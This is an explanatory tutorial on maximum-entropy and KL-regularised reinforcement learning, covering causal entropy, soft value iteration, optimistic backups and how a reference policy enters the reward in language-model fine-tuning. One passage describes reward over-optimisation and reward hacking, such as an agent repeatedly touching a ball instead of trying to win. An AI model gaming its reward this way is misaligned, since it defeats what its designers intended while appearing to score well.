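# Maximum-Entropy and KL-Regularised Reinforcement Learning: How a Reference Distribution Enters the Reward

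## What is being maximised, and why compare a policy with a reference distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system to make decisions. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Maximum-entropy and KL-regularised reinforcement learning change what the system maximises. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for behaving randomly, while KL-regularised methods subtract a penalty for behaving differently from another system, called the reference. The two are closely related, and researchers use both to learn from records of past decisions and to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT.

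### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is the situation in which a decision must be made, an action is one of the options available there, and a reward is the number received after the action. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these terms with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and leaves it off otherwise. The thermostat controls only the switch. How fast the room warms or cools depends on the room, and the learner has to discover it by trial and error.

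The next reward alone is a poor guide to action, since heating a very cold room may earn nothing for some time. The usual target is therefore the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present onwards. Many applications give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is mildly preferred. The return can differ from run to run because the policy or the environment may be random. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

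### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It is therefore already a policy, and we can define its actions in two ways.

*From r to Q* (2024) formalises the token-level view, in which the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. The environment is trivial because each action only appends a token to the text. At the response level, the state is the prompt and the whole response is a single action. This is a bandit problem, meaning that the episode ends after one action and one reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the lack of dynamics to explore as the main attraction of the bandit view.

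The two descriptions fit together because of how the model generates text. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, writes the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score for the finished response becomes the reward for the last token, and every earlier token gets zero reward. Discounting would make the return differ from the score, and Lambert reports that virtually all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback set γ to 1, since the score applies to the response as a whole.

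Algorithms built on the two views differ in detail. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, usually estimates a separate credit for each token, while several newer methods give every token in a response the same credit. The policy and its expected reward are the same under both views.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a policy is. For a given state it is the average of minus the log-probability of what the policy does:

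H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

A policy that chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has entropy 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, using natural logarithms. An even split has entropy 0.693, the maximum for two options, and a policy that always picks the same option has entropy 0. For a sequence of decisions, the relevant quantity is the causal entropy, which sums the entropy of each action given only the observations available when that action is chosen.

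The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, over samples from the first:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Let π be the 0.9/0.1 policy again, and let the reference π_ref be an even split. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero only if the two distributions were equal. Swapping the distributions gives a different value, 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511, so the divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

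In this field, "the KL penalty" normally means the reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), which averages over the trained policy's actions. It is large when the policy often takes actions that the reference rarely takes. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), averages over the reference's actions instead, so it is large when the policy rarely takes actions that the reference often takes. If a policy always picks the first of the two options and the reference picks each equally often, the reverse KL is 0.693, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to the second option, which the reference picks half the time.

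Reverse KL is a practical default because online training already generates samples from the current policy, so estimating it only requires computing the probability of those samples under the reference. The choice between reverse and forward KL also affects the result. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different formula for the best policy under each penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggested that this was probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than the task can use. This is thin support for a general rule, since it covers only one model and one kind of task.

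### Why the highest expected reward is not enough

Maximising reward alone does not require randomness. As Murphy notes, any standard decision problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one deterministic optimal policy. In a single decision, expected reward is an average of the options' rewards, weighted by the probability of choosing each. This average cannot exceed the largest reward, so always choosing the best option is optimal. The same argument applies to each state in a problem with several steps, if an action's value includes the rewards that follow it.

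Always choosing the highest-scoring response is a problem when the scores are inexact. If a scorer rates two responses 0.81 and 0.80, the gap may be noise, yet maximising expected reward means giving the first response every time. A policy that has settled on one option also stops gathering evidence about the others. Murphy compares a rule that favours the higher estimate with one that chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. The exponential rule is more random when the estimates are close than when they are far apart. It chooses the better option 55% of the time for estimates of 4.90 and 5.10, and almost always for estimates of 1 and 9.

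An entropy bonus encourages this kind of spread, but it doesn't account for which alternatives should be much more probable than others. This matters for a language model because its vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and at most points in a sentence nearly all of them would produce nonsense.

### Acting on poor information

Maximisation also magnifies errors in the estimates it relies on. How badly depends on whether the learner can test them.

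In online learning, the policy being trained repeatedly acts, observes the results and learns from them. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy, and the learner may not know what it was. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is appealing because collecting new data is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and can be dangerous in driving or medicine. Arrangements between the two are common. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes training systems for language-model agents in which workers keep generating text with an outdated copy of the model while the current copy learns from that text as it arrives.

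A hospital's records might cover thousands of patients on one dose of a drug, with an average outcome of 0.7, and none on double that dose. A neural network fitted to the records will still produce an estimate for the double dose. If that estimate is 0.9, a learner that maximises estimated reward will prescribe the double dose. If the estimate is wrong, an online learner would soon find out, though its first patients might be harmed. An offline learner gets no new outcomes to correct the estimate. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the data correct value estimates only at the actions they contain, so estimates for actions far from the data can be wrong by any amount. The problem extends to states, because a new policy may reach situations that the dataset does not cover at all, as *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement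 Learning* (2022) observes.

According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), standard online algorithms can fail catastrophically for this reason when run on fixed data. Copying the behaviour policy avoids most of this risk, but the copy often performs no better than the original, which is inadequate when the original is mediocre. Offline learning needs a way to depart from the behaviour policy where the data support doing so and stay close to it elsewhere.

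Language models often have the same problem, even though they can usually generate as many new responses as their developers can pay for, because their reward is often learned from limited data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then maximises the reward model's score. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The responses in that last stage are new, but the reward model was fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, so a response unlike anything in that set receives an extrapolated score, as the double dose did. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable with a learned reward, and lists the symptoms of training that has gone wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language,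 and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematical problem is right. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used such rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts in its last training stage. DeepSeek R1's final stage used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general use. An automatic check removes the guesswork about whatever it checks, but a check of the final answer does not assess whether the working is sound or readable. Even an exact reward can poorly reflect what its designers want. In an example from Murphy, a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Exploiting a reward this way is called reward hacking.

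### The objective

A reference distribution indicates which actions are familiar, information that neither reward nor entropy provides. In offline learning, the natural reference is the behaviour policy, because the dataset covers the actions it takes often well. In language model fine-tuning, the reference is usually the model from before the current stage of training, because it already writes fluent text and its developers want to keep its abilities. Familiar actions are not necessarily good, and a poor reference will hold back a policy that could have improved on it.

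The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the policy's divergence from the reference multiplied by a temperature β. In the earlier example of two options with an even reference, now with rewards of 1 and 0, a policy that always takes the better option scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.653 at β = 0.5. The 0.9/0.1 policy scores higher, at 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.716. The reference itself has no penalty and scores 0.5. At β = 0.1, the deterministic policy scores higher than the 0.9/0.1 policy, 0.931 against 0.863. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference to gain reward.

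For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the trained policy, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x))

where r is the reward and E denotes the average over prompts and responses. Zhang writes the same expression for any context and outcome, so that x may equally be the text so far and y the next token. In words, the objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference.

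## What is the maximum causal entropy objective?

One standard derivation of the entropy bonus starts from a prediction problem. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) wanted to predict someone's next decision from a record of their past ones. One of their examples is a mechanic who tests and replaces parts until a car starts. The predictor knows how the car responds to each repair but not the mechanic's goal, which might be a low bill for the owner, a high profit or a quick job.

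Their method summarises behaviour with features, which are numbers attached to each state and action. For the mechanic these are the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The predictor then looks for a policy whose average features equal the observed averages. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the mechanic's unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the averages earns the same expected reward as the mechanic's own policy, whatever the weights are. Usually many policies match, and the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random one, because it assumes the least beyond the data.

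### Causal conditioning

For decisions made over time, "most random" has several possible meanings. Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probability of the actions given the states:

P(a₁…a_T || s₁…s_T) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₁, s₂, a₁) × … × P(a_T | s₁…s_T, a₁…a_{T−1})

Causal entropy conditions each action only on the states seen so far, whereas ordinary conditional entropy conditions it on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Suppose a walker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and the next state is the street they end up on. Once the street is known, the turn is certain, so the ordinary conditional entropy is 0. The causal entropy is 0.693 nats, which is the uncertainty of someone predicting the turn before it happens.

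The causal entropy is the expected negative log of this product, which equals the sum of the entropies of the separate choices. It is never smaller than the conditional entropy, because knowing the future cannot increase uncertainty on average.

Another candidate is the entropy of the whole trajectory, states and actions together. Gleave and Toyer show that this equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising it would therefore favour actions with unpredictable outcomes. An action that triggers a fair coin toss in the environment would add 0.693 nats to the objective even if the policy always took it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy" and warns that it draws policies towards the most random parts of the environment.

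The full problem is to find the policy that maximises causal entropy, subject to two constraints. The policy's average features must equal the observed ones, and its action probabilities must sum to one in every state. The environment's transition probabilities are fixed inputs.

### The backward recursion

The standard way to handle the feature constraints is to give each feature a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the weighted mismatch to the objective. This mismatch is between the policy's expected features and the observed averages. The observed averages do not depend on the policy, so for fixed weights θ the policy has to maximise the expected sum of θ·f(s, a) plus the entropy of each choice, where f(s, a) is the list of features. Here θ·f(s, a) acts as a reward, so we can write it as r(s, a).

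Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, solves this problem by starting at the last step. In the final state s, the policy must maximise

Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) − log π(a | s)]

Let V(s) = log Σ exp r(s, a). The numbers exp(r(s, a) − V(s)) then sum to one over the actions, so they form a probability distribution. Substituting this distribution turns the expression into

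V(s) − KL(π(· | s) || exp(r(s, ·) − V(s)))

Only the KL divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy at the last step is therefore π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a) − V(s)), and its objective value is V(s), the soft value of the state.

At the step before, an action earns its own reward and leads to a next state s′, from which the best attainable total is V(s′). The same argument applies once the reward is replaced by the reward plus the average soft value of what follows:

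Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Repeating these three lines for each earlier step, back to the first, gives the whole policy. This procedure is called soft value iteration, and the formula for Q is called a "backup" because it carries values from later states back to earlier ones. Discounting multiplies E[V(s′)] by γ. Levine notes that this is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step.

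For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, the soft value is log(e + 1) = 1.313, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The average Q under this policy is 0.731 and its entropy is 0.582, which add up to the soft value of 1.313.

The recursion also makes the policy favour states that leave it more good options. A state with two actions worth 1 each has soft value 1 + log 2 = 1.693, while a state with a single action worth 1 has soft value 1. When choosing between these two states, the policy picks the one with two actions twice as often as the other. This preference depends on how the designer lists the actions, since splitting the single action into two identical ones would also raise that state's soft value by log 2.

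Ziebart and colleagues call log Σ exp a "softmax", but most machine-learning texts use that name for the policy formula. With n actions, log Σ exp of the Q-values lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus log n. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives V(s) = max Q(s, a), the update used in value iteration, Richard Bellman's 1957 method for finding the policy with the highest expected return. In the two-action example, the value then becomes 1, and the policy always takes the first action.

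To find the weights, the predictor starts with a guess, runs the recursion, and compares the resulting policy's average features with the observed ones. If the mechanic spends less time per job than the policy does, the predictor lowers the weight on time and runs the recursion again. Ziebart and colleagues show that the problem is convex when the unknowns are the causally conditioned probabilities of whole sequences, so these steps converge to the best weights. Gleave and Toyer call the same problem non-convex in general because they treat the action probabilities in each state as the unknowns.

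### What the minimax theorem justifies

Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy is also the safest prediction in a particular sense. Log-loss is minus the log of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Their theorem concerns

min over P, max over P̃, of E_P̃[−log P(actions || states)]

where P is the prediction and P̃ is the true behaviour, which may be anything that matches the observed feature averages under the known dynamics. The policy with the most causal entropy solves this problem, so no other prediction has a smaller worst-case loss.

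A single decision shows why. Suppose we know only that a driver takes the motorway 70% of the time and otherwise takes one of two side roads. Maximum entropy gives each side road a probability of 0.15, and the average log-loss is then 0.819 however she divides her time between them. A predictor who guesses 0.25 and 0.05 does better if she strongly prefers the first side road, but has a loss of 1.148 if the second is the only side road she uses.

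The guarantee requires correct feature averages and known dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues also assume that some policy can achieve the averages and that the fitted policy gives every action some probability. They say that maximising conditional or joint entropy and then averaging over future states does not give this guarantee. The theorem justifies randomness as a description of what the predictor doesn't know about someone else's behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agent with a known reward should act at random.

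Their experiments test the method as a model of imperfect behaviour. In one, the researchers recorded five 100-step attempts by a deliberately noisy controller to hover a simulated helicopter. An earlier method looked for a cost function under which the demonstrated flight would be optimal, and performed poorly because no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy model matches the demonstrations' average performance by construction, and the best controller for the cost function it learned did at least as well as the demonstrations. In the car-repair task, the model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. Both tests used simulated decision-makers. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, also applied the approach to human behaviour, including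 taxi drivers' routes over more than 100,000 miles.

### From prediction to control

In a control problem, the designer already has a reward and wants a policy. The objective keeps the form it had for fixed weights, with a temperature β on the entropy:

E[Σ r(s_t, a_t) + β H(π(· | s_t))]

where the sum runs over the steps. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a training algorithm of the same name, uses this objective and notes that dividing the reward by β has the same effect as multiplying the entropy by β. The recursion changes accordingly. The backup for Q stays as it was, the soft value becomes V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the policy becomes exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

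The prediction problem did not need β because the data determined the size of the weights. A demonstrator who almost always makes the best choice produces large weights and a nearly deterministic policy. In control, there is no demonstrator to imitate, so the designer has to choose β. The minimax theorem also no longer applies, so the entropy bonus is justified by practical benefits, such as continued exploration and less sensitivity to small differences in an inexact reward.

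### Conditioning on success

Levine's tutorial derives the same objective from probability theory, and the derivation shows what goes wrong if the "causal" part is left out. He gives each step a binary variable for whether it was "optimal" and sets the probability that it was to exp(r(s, a)). This requires rewards of zero or less, so one can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't affect the choice of actions. He then calculates how probable each action is given that every step was optimal. This assumes a uniform prior over actions, but any other prior can be included in the reward.

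By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given success is proportional to its probability under the environment's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Working backwards as before, with V(s) now standing for the log-probability of success from state s onwards, gives almost the same recursion. The formulas for V and the policy do not change, but the backup becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

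This optimistic backup averages the exponentials of the next states' values, so a single excellent outcome can dominate it however improbable that outcome is. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky action worth 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The optimistic backup values the risky action at log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 5.4. The backup from soft value iteration gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. With β = 1, the resulting policies are very different:

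| Backup | Value of safe action | Value of risky action | Probability of taking the risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + log E[exp V] | 1 | 5.4 | 98.8% | 0.11 |
| r + E[V] | 1 | 0.1 | 28.9% | 0.74 |

The error comes from conditioning on success. The agent won the prize in most successful runs of the risky action, so conditioning on success raises the probability of winning from 1% to 99.6%. This is a correct inference about past runs, but the agent's chance of winning the next time it takes the risk is still 1%. Levine describes the mistake as letting the agent control the environment, with a penalty on how far it departs from the true dynamics. The gamble's expected reward under the altered odds is 9.96, and subtracting the KL divergence between the altered and true odds, 4.56, leaves 5.4.

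His correction is to fix the dynamics. Take the distribution over trajectories given success, and look for the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, that a policy could produce in the real environment. Both distributions now contain the same transition probabilities, so these cancel from the log-ratio:

−KL = E[Σ r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)] + constant

The average of −log π(a_t | s_t) is the entropy of the policy at that step, so the right-hand side is expected reward plus causal entropy. Maximising it restores the backup r + E[V]. This is variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. The family is restricted here because the agent can change only its policy.

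The optimistic backup is never lower than the corrected one, because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The gap depends on how widely the outcomes vary relative to the temperature. At β = 10, the optimistic value of the same gamble is only 0.17. Gleave and Toyer give an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a long path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, but the optimistic calculation subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, for assuming the good outcome, and so values it at about 0.31. If later rewards are discounted enough, an agent using the optimistic backup will choose the shortcut.

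Ziebart and colleagues compared the two backups as predictors of behaviour. In their pursuit game, three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1 that depended on the agent. In each of six versions of the game, the researchers trained both models on five sequences of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better than the model whose action values follow the optimistic backup. The simulated agents followed optimal policies for varying planning horizons, so they took the chance of a failed move into account, whereas the optimistic model treated them as if they could ignore it.

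Offline methods can fail in a related way when they train a model on past data to predict actions, then request the actions that go with a high return. Paster (2022) explains in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a high return in the data may have been luck, in which case repeating the actions won't reproduce it. Paster proposes grouping similar trajectories and conditioning on each group's average return. This brought the achieved returns much closer to the requested ones in tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a random opponent.

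*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a definition of success that does not match the objective used to judge the policy, rather than to conditioning on success itself. The gamble supports this. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(r), a prize of 10 counts e⁹ times as much as a reward of 1. If the probability is instead one tenth of the reward, the safe action succeeds 10% of the time and the risky one 1% of the time, so conditioning on success selects the safe action with probability 0.91. However, the exponential definition produces the entropy bonus, so anyone deriving the maximum-entropy objective this way still has to hold the dynamics fixed.

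### Text, tools and users

When each action has only one possible result, E[V(s′)] and log E[exp V(s′)] both equal V(s′), so the two backups agree. Gleave and Toyer show that the policy from soft value iteration then gives each possible trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Working step by step therefore gives the same answer as working with whole trajectories.

Plain text generation has this property because the chosen token determines the next state, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. A model can give many answers to one prompt, but all of that randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens.

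An agent that uses tools or talks to people also receives text that it did not write. Murphy notes that the effect of its actions is then typically unknown and possibly random, and that some actions may be irreversible. Using a tool does not by itself bring back the difference between the backups. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) observes that transitions remain deterministic if the tool adds no randomness. A calculator is such a tool, since it always returns the same answer to the same input. Transitions can be random when the agent talks to people, because two users may reply quite differently to the same question.

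Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out the consequences for the KL-regularised objective. Their recursion averages the next state's value over the possible replies, as the corrected backup does. They then rearrange it to express the final reward of a conversation under the optimal policy π*:

reward = β Σ log [π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h)] + V(s₁) + Σ [V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})]]

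Here a_h is everything the model writes in turn h, and s_h is the conversation up to that point. The last sum measures how much better, by chance, the replies turned out than the average reply to the same message. It is zero when replies are deterministic.

This matters for methods that learn from pairs of conversations, one ranked above the other. Both conversations start from the same prompt, so V(s₁) cancels, but the last sum, which represents luck, does not. If one user volunteers a useful hint, that conversation may rank higher even though the model's messages were no better, and training that ignores the last sum will credit the model for the hint. Xiong and colleagues avoid the problem by working on mathematics with a code interpreter, whose output depends only on the code. Their training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions,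 from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. They warn that the same training is biased for conversations with a person or another language model, and cannot reach the optimal policy there. They suggest estimating the luck with a separately trained value model, but did not test this.

Agent training commonly excludes the tool's text from the update. In *A²TGPO* (2026), for example, only the tokens that the model wrote contribute to the policy gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the policy. This prevents training from treating the tool's tokens as the model's choices, but luck in the tool's replies still affects comparisons between conversations. When a method samples new conversations and follows the gradient of the average return, a lucky reply still inflates the score of one conversation, but replies occur at their true frequencies,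 so over many samples the estimate approaches the expected value that the corrected backup requires.

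## How does a reference distribution enter the reward?

A change to the reward converts the maximum-entropy objective into the KL-regularised one. For a single decision, let

r′(a) = r(a) + β log π_ref(a)

The added part, β log π_ref(a), is the log-reference term. A maximum-entropy learner that receives r′ instead of r maximises E[r′] + βH(π). Substituting the definitions of r′ and entropy gives

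E[r′] + βH(π) = Σ π(a) [r(a) + β log π_ref(a)] − β Σ π(a) log π(a)

Both sums average over the policy's own actions, so the logarithms can go together:

E[r′] + βH(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) [log π(a) − log π_ref(a)]

The last sum is the KL divergence, and therefore

E[r′] + βH(π) = E[r] − β KL(π || π_ref)

This holds for every policy, not only the best one, so the two objectives rank all policies alike and have the same gradient. Anyone with a working maximum-entropy algorithm can therefore add a KL penalty by changing only the rewards. This does not work for the forward KL, which averages over the reference's actions, because no reward attached to the policy's actions reproduces it.

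The log-reference term is added to the reward, a sign that is easy to get wrong. With discrete actions, π_ref(a) is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. Adding it therefore never raises the reward, and lowers it most for actions that are rare under the reference. Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019) use this form in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, writing the objective as r − log π + log π_ref at each step, with a temperature of 1. Other papers define a penalty of −log π_ref and subtract it, which is equivalent. Subtracting log π_ref would reward the policy for actions that are unlikely under the reference.

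### A running example

Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question. Answer A is the usual one, but it is wrong and scores 0. Answers B and C both score 1, and the reference gives C much less often than B. With β = 0.1, the reshaped rewards are:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward r | β log π_ref | Reshaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
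| B | 0.09 | 1 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

B and C have the same original reward, but B's reshaped reward is higher by 0.22. This difference is β times the logarithm of 9, where 9 is the ratio of B's reference probability to C's.

We can check the identity on a policy that gives the answers probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its average reshaped reward is 0.561 and its entropy is 0.950, so the maximum-entropy objective is 0.561 + 0.095 = 0.656. Its average original reward is 0.8 and its divergence from the reference is 1.437, so the KL-regularised objective is 0.8 − 0.144 = 0.656 as well.

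The KL penalty thus has two parts, a reference term and an entropy term. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) compares the reference term to a shaping reward, an extra reward that steers learning, and notes that the entropy term discourages deterministic solutions. Without the entropy term, a learner given the reshaped rewards would answer B every time, since B's reward of 0.76 is the largest of the three. With it, the best policy spreads its probability over the answers in proportions that depend on β.

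### Uniform references

If the reference gives each of n actions probability 1/n, the log-reference term is −β log n for all of them. The KL-regularised objective then equals the maximum-entropy objective minus β log n. For three answers at β = 0.1, β log n is 0.110. Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, so maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the special case of a uniform reference. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe the KL penalty as a bit more general than the entropy bonus.

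The constant is harmless only if the policy cannot change how often it applies. Over a fixed number of steps, or an endless discounted sequence, its total is the same for every policy. In a language model, the policy affects when a response ends, so an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards uniform tokens are different objectives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log n is 11.5, so at β = 0.1 they differ by 1.15 for every token written. The entropy bonus rewards a long random response, while the KL penalty penalises any token that is less than fully random.

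With continuous actions, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, densities replace probabilities. A density can exceed 1, so the log-reference term can be positive, but the KL divergence is still never negative. A uniform density also needs a bounded range of actions, as Galashov and colleagues note. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as a base density that is the same in every state. Strictly, the density must also be flat across actions, as the paper's uniform prior is, or the log-reference term will still favour some actions over others.

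Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies that behave quite differently. Hussing and colleagues used the entropy bonus to reduce this difference, since pulling both policies towards the uniform policy also keeps them near each other. If the runs' action values in some state differ by at most Δ, a temperature of at least Δ/κ keeps the KL divergence between their policies in that state below 2κ. A single run has no access to another run's values, so the researchers instead used the disagreement between two value estimates within the run. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and roughly halved the variance of returns, but modestly slowed learning.

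A non-uniform reference also fixes a weakness of the entropy bonus. With the bonus, listing an action twice raises a state's soft value even though the situation is no better. Under a KL penalty, the best attainable value stays the same if the two copies split the original action's reference probability. Changing the units of a continuous action, such as a force, also shifts the policy's entropy but not its KL divergence from the reference.

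### Sequences of tokens and actions

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-reference term for the response is a sum over tokens. If the reference gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the tokens contribute −0.069, −0.022 and −0.011 at β = 0.1, for a total of −0.102.

The log-reference term is a sum over tokens, so its magnitude grows with the length of the response. If the reference's own text has an average log-probability of −1 per token, the term for a 500-token response is −50 at β = 0.1, which far outweighs a reward of 1. When the policy equals the reference, the entropy bonus averages +50, so the net penalty is zero. Without the entropy bonus, the log-reference term would train the model to write very short responses.

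When an environment responds between actions, its probabilities drop out. The probability of a whole trajectory under the policy is

P_π = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The reference produces the same trajectory with probability P_ref, in which π_ref takes the place of π and every p is unchanged. Dividing one by the other leaves only the actions:

log (P_π / P_ref) = Σ log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

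Averaged over the policy's trajectories, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is the expected sum of the KL divergences at the states the policy visits. Suppose a model's two messages to a user have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 under the policy and 0.25 and 0.4 under the reference. The log-ratio is then log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.386. The user's reply between the two messages adds nothing to the log-ratio, even if its probability was one in a thousand, because that probability is the same under the policy and the reference.

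A language model also predicts the user's words. The policy and the reference usually assign these words different probabilities, so these predicted probabilities do not cancel in the log-ratio, as the user's real probabilities would. An implementation that sums log-ratios over the entire transcript therefore penalises the policy for text it did not write.

Galashov and colleagues multiply both the reward and the penalty at step t by γ^t, so the identity holds at each step with r′ discounted as a whole. Programs may still define action values differently. Schulman and colleagues leave the current step's penalty out of the action value and subtract it when they compute the state value. Folding the log-reference term into the reward includes it in the action value. The state values agree under both conventions, but the action values differ by β log π_ref(a | s), so code that mixes the two counts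 the reference term twice or not at all.

### KL control

The penalty came into reinforcement learning from control theory, where it originally applied to the movement of the system and not to the choice of actions. In Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a cost for the states it visits plus the KL divergence between the probabilities it chose and the passive dynamics, meaning how the system would move if left alone. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write this cost over whole trajectories. If p is the controlled distribution, q the passive one and R the sum of state costs, the controller minimises

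KL(p || q) + E_p[R]

and the lowest attainable cost is −log E_q[exp(−R)].

Written with rewards instead of costs, that formula is the optimistic backup, which overvalues a gamble that an agent can only take or refuse. In Todorov's problems, the controller can also improve the odds, subject to a KL penalty, so 5.4 is the correct value for a 1% chance of a reward of 10. If the controller can only choose among actions, it can't change the odds this way, and the backup uses the ordinary average over next states again.

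Todorov accepted this restrictive assumption because it makes the problem much easier to solve. Let z(x) be the exponential of minus the lowest cost from state x onwards. Then

z(x) = exp(−R(x)) Σ q(x′ | x) z(x′)

where R(x) is the cost of state x. The equation is linear in z, and the usual search for the best action at each step has disappeared. Size remains an obstacle. Kappen and colleagues tried the method on a puzzle in which a program moves blocks between neighbouring positions on a ring, with random legal moves as the passive dynamics. An exact solution for four blocks, six positions and 11 moves needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, so for larger puzzles they used approximations.

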